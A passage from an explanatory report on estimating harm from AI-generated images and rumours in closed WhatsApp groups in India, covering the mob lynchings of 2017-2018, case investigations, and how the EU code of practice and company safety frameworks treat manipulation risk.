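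The limit would be looser if people saw fewer partisan images or if images for rival parties cancelled out. The experiment also measured issue attitudes and hostility rather than party support. If the limit holds, the overall ratio *R* falls from 125 to about 18. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives about 540 changed views per million people, with a plausible range of roughly 125 to 2,300. The original estimate of 100 per million lies just below this range because it used the lowest value for three of the five factors. The method cannot represent an effect of zero, which the experiments do not rule out.

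Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they are prone to different errors. The 2023 pilot and the 2024 study both found few AI-made items, but both relied on donated messages from rural or mostly rural India. A deepfake that spread mainly through groups whose messages people refuse to donate would be missing from both.

### Why averages miss rare deaths

The estimates so far are averages, so we can learn little from them about the worst harms in closed groups. BBC's *Social media rumours in India* reports that mobs killed at least 31 people in 23 incidents over two years, after false rumours spread on WhatsApp and other social media. India had about 200 million WhatsApp users at the time, or about 6.5 million for every death, so a study of 3,547 donors would have almost no chance of including a victim.

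A small change in people's average response can also hide a large change in the risk of a mob attack. Suppose 200 people in a village hear a rumour, each independently has a 5% chance of joining an attack, and an attack needs at least 20 people. The chance of an attack is then about 0.27%. If a more convincing video raises each person's chance of joining to 10%, the chance of an attack rises to about 53%, which is about 200 times as high.

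People in a real village influence one another, so the true relationship could be steeper or flatter than this. But it is rarely a straight line, so multiplying an average effect by the number of readers can give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

Counting attacks before and after a new technology arrives doesn't solve the problem either. Twenty-three attacks in two years is about 11.5 a year. If AI raised the rate by 20%, it would add about 2.3 attacks a year, but chance alone would often move the annual count by three or four. The real count varies even more, since 20 of the 23 attacks took place between April and July 2018.

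The counts depend on definitions. Lowy Institute reports about 70 attacks over child-kidnapping rumours and 36 deaths from the start of 2017. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* reports at least 16 lynchings and 29 deaths in a few months of 2018, based on cases in which officials blamed misinformation. The BBC searched more than 30 million English-language articles and required confirmation from other news outlets. Its figure of 31 is safest treated as a minimum because it includes only fatal attacks that reached the national press or something close to it.

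### What a case investigation can establish

Investigating single cases can show how a message led to harm, even when nobody can estimate how often that happens. The BBC traced one clip that went viral in June 2018. It seemed to show a man on a motorbike kidnapping a child, and the accompanying messages placed the scene in Bangalore. Mobs killed an estimated ten people.

The clip came from a safety video by a child welfare group in Pakistan. In the original, the man brings the child back and holds up a sign about how easily children can be kidnapped in Karachi. Somebody cut out that ending. The edited clip was a cheapfake that required no AI, and it was one of the deadliest items in the history of WhatsApp.

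Investigators can also check whether a rumour had any local basis. An Indian Express investigation, summarised in KidzSearch's *Indian WhatsApp lynchings*, found that almost none of the places where lynchings happened had recorded a child abduction in the previous three months. It also found that some instigators had used the fear of kidnappers to settle old scores. In those cases the rumour may have helped gather a crowd for an attack that somebody already wanted.

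LSE researchers found that mobs used WhatsApp to mobilise, to defend their violence and sometimes to circulate images of it, so a rumour on an attacker's phone is weak evidence of cause unless it arrived before the attack. Police can read encrypted messages on a phone they have seized and unlocked, so they can often establish when each suspect received the rumour and what the group wrote next. Finding the original sender is harder. After mob killings in the state of Jharkhand, police told reporters that they still did not know who had sent the messages, according to Digital Trends.

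Even a complete record of one attack can't establish that WhatsApp was necessary for it. The Lowy Institute argues against putting too much blame on the app and points to another 29 deaths in vigilante violence over cow protection. Investigators could test the role of a rumour by comparing attacked villages with similar villages that received the same message but stayed calm. If the calm villages had a quicker police response or a trusted leader who denied the rumour, that would suggest why the message led to violence only in some places.

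To attribute harm to AI, investigators would also need to establish that the item was made with AI and that one made without it would not have had the same result. Someone could use AI to set a fake kidnapping in a street that the villagers recognise, which was not possible with the Karachi clip. Whether a familiar setting makes an attack more likely is unknown.

### How companies and the European Union treat manipulation

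The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and chemical ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It gives particular weight to long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. AI-generated forwarded messages and covert agents in closed groups could both fit this definition.

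The code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Those that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of each risk, monitoring their models after release and giving outside evaluators access. If their model contributes to someone's death, directly or indirectly, they must report it within ten days of learning that the model was involved. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

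Company frameworks are less developed on manipulation than on weapons or cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher replied that manipulation is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than other severe risks.

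OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework includes manipulation again but calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three risks but is still developing a method for manipulation. That seems to fall short of the code, unless the company makes the estimate in unpublished documents.

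OpenAI prefers to monitor manipulation after release. This suits chatbots, because the company can examine conversations on its own systems. It works less well for a picture that someone generates and forwards on WhatsApp, where OpenAI can no longer follow it. It doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google counts only harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which seems to exclude someone who only receives a forwarded picture. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its manipulation experiments in India, Britain and the United States as related work.

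Anthropic assesses manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet regulations. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation.

These frameworks focus on very large harms, and the lynchings might not be large enough to count. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The 31 deaths reported by the BBC came from 23 fatal incidents, so no single incident can have killed more than nine people. An evaluator who wants a company to act on this kind of harm may need to show that one model contributed to a series of attacks, or rely on the EU's rule for reporting a single death.

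### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should publish the factors behind a harm estimate as well as the estimate itself, and state whether each factor was measured in closed groups, taken from another setting or assumed. The evaluator should also report the population, the dates, the types of message and the detector's recall on current generators. The EU code asks developers to consider how far a test resembles the real world, and a list of differences between the laboratory and the group chat would help them do so.

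For the worked example, a summary might read: "In donated groups in Uttar Pradesh in spring 2024, partisan AI images may have changed the views of about 125 to 2,300 people per million. We took the effect estimate from other settings and have not subtracted the effect ordinary images would have had. The figure excludes video, audio, text and AI agents." Evaluators should report the gross and net figures side by side whenever they can estimate both.

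Deaths and other severe harms belong in a separate section, with the evidence for each link between the message and the act, because averaging these harms into a single score would hide them.

Examples are more useful to developers than percentages. If an evaluator sends developers fingerprints of harmful images or the wording of suspicious messages, they may be able to find matches in their logs and identify the model and account involved. The evaluator should first remove anything that identifies group members and check that the donors' consent covers this use. A regulator needs to know whether a match exists, because a forwarded file usually carries no reliable record of which model made it.

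Some claims go beyond what the current data can support:

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| AI changed the result of an election | Effects on votes, by constituency, and the counterfactual |
| AI manipulated millions of people, based on the size of their groups | Who saw the items and whether they changed their minds |
| AI-made content is rising in closed groups, based on fact-checks or tips | Repeated samples tested with the same detector |
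| A particular company's model caused an attack | A match in its logs, the timing of messages and other possible causes |
| AI persuasion is harmless because only 1.1% of images were AI-made | Data on voice notes, video, text and agents, and on rare severe harm |
| Nobody has died because of an AI-made rumour | Investigations that check whether AI made the rumour |
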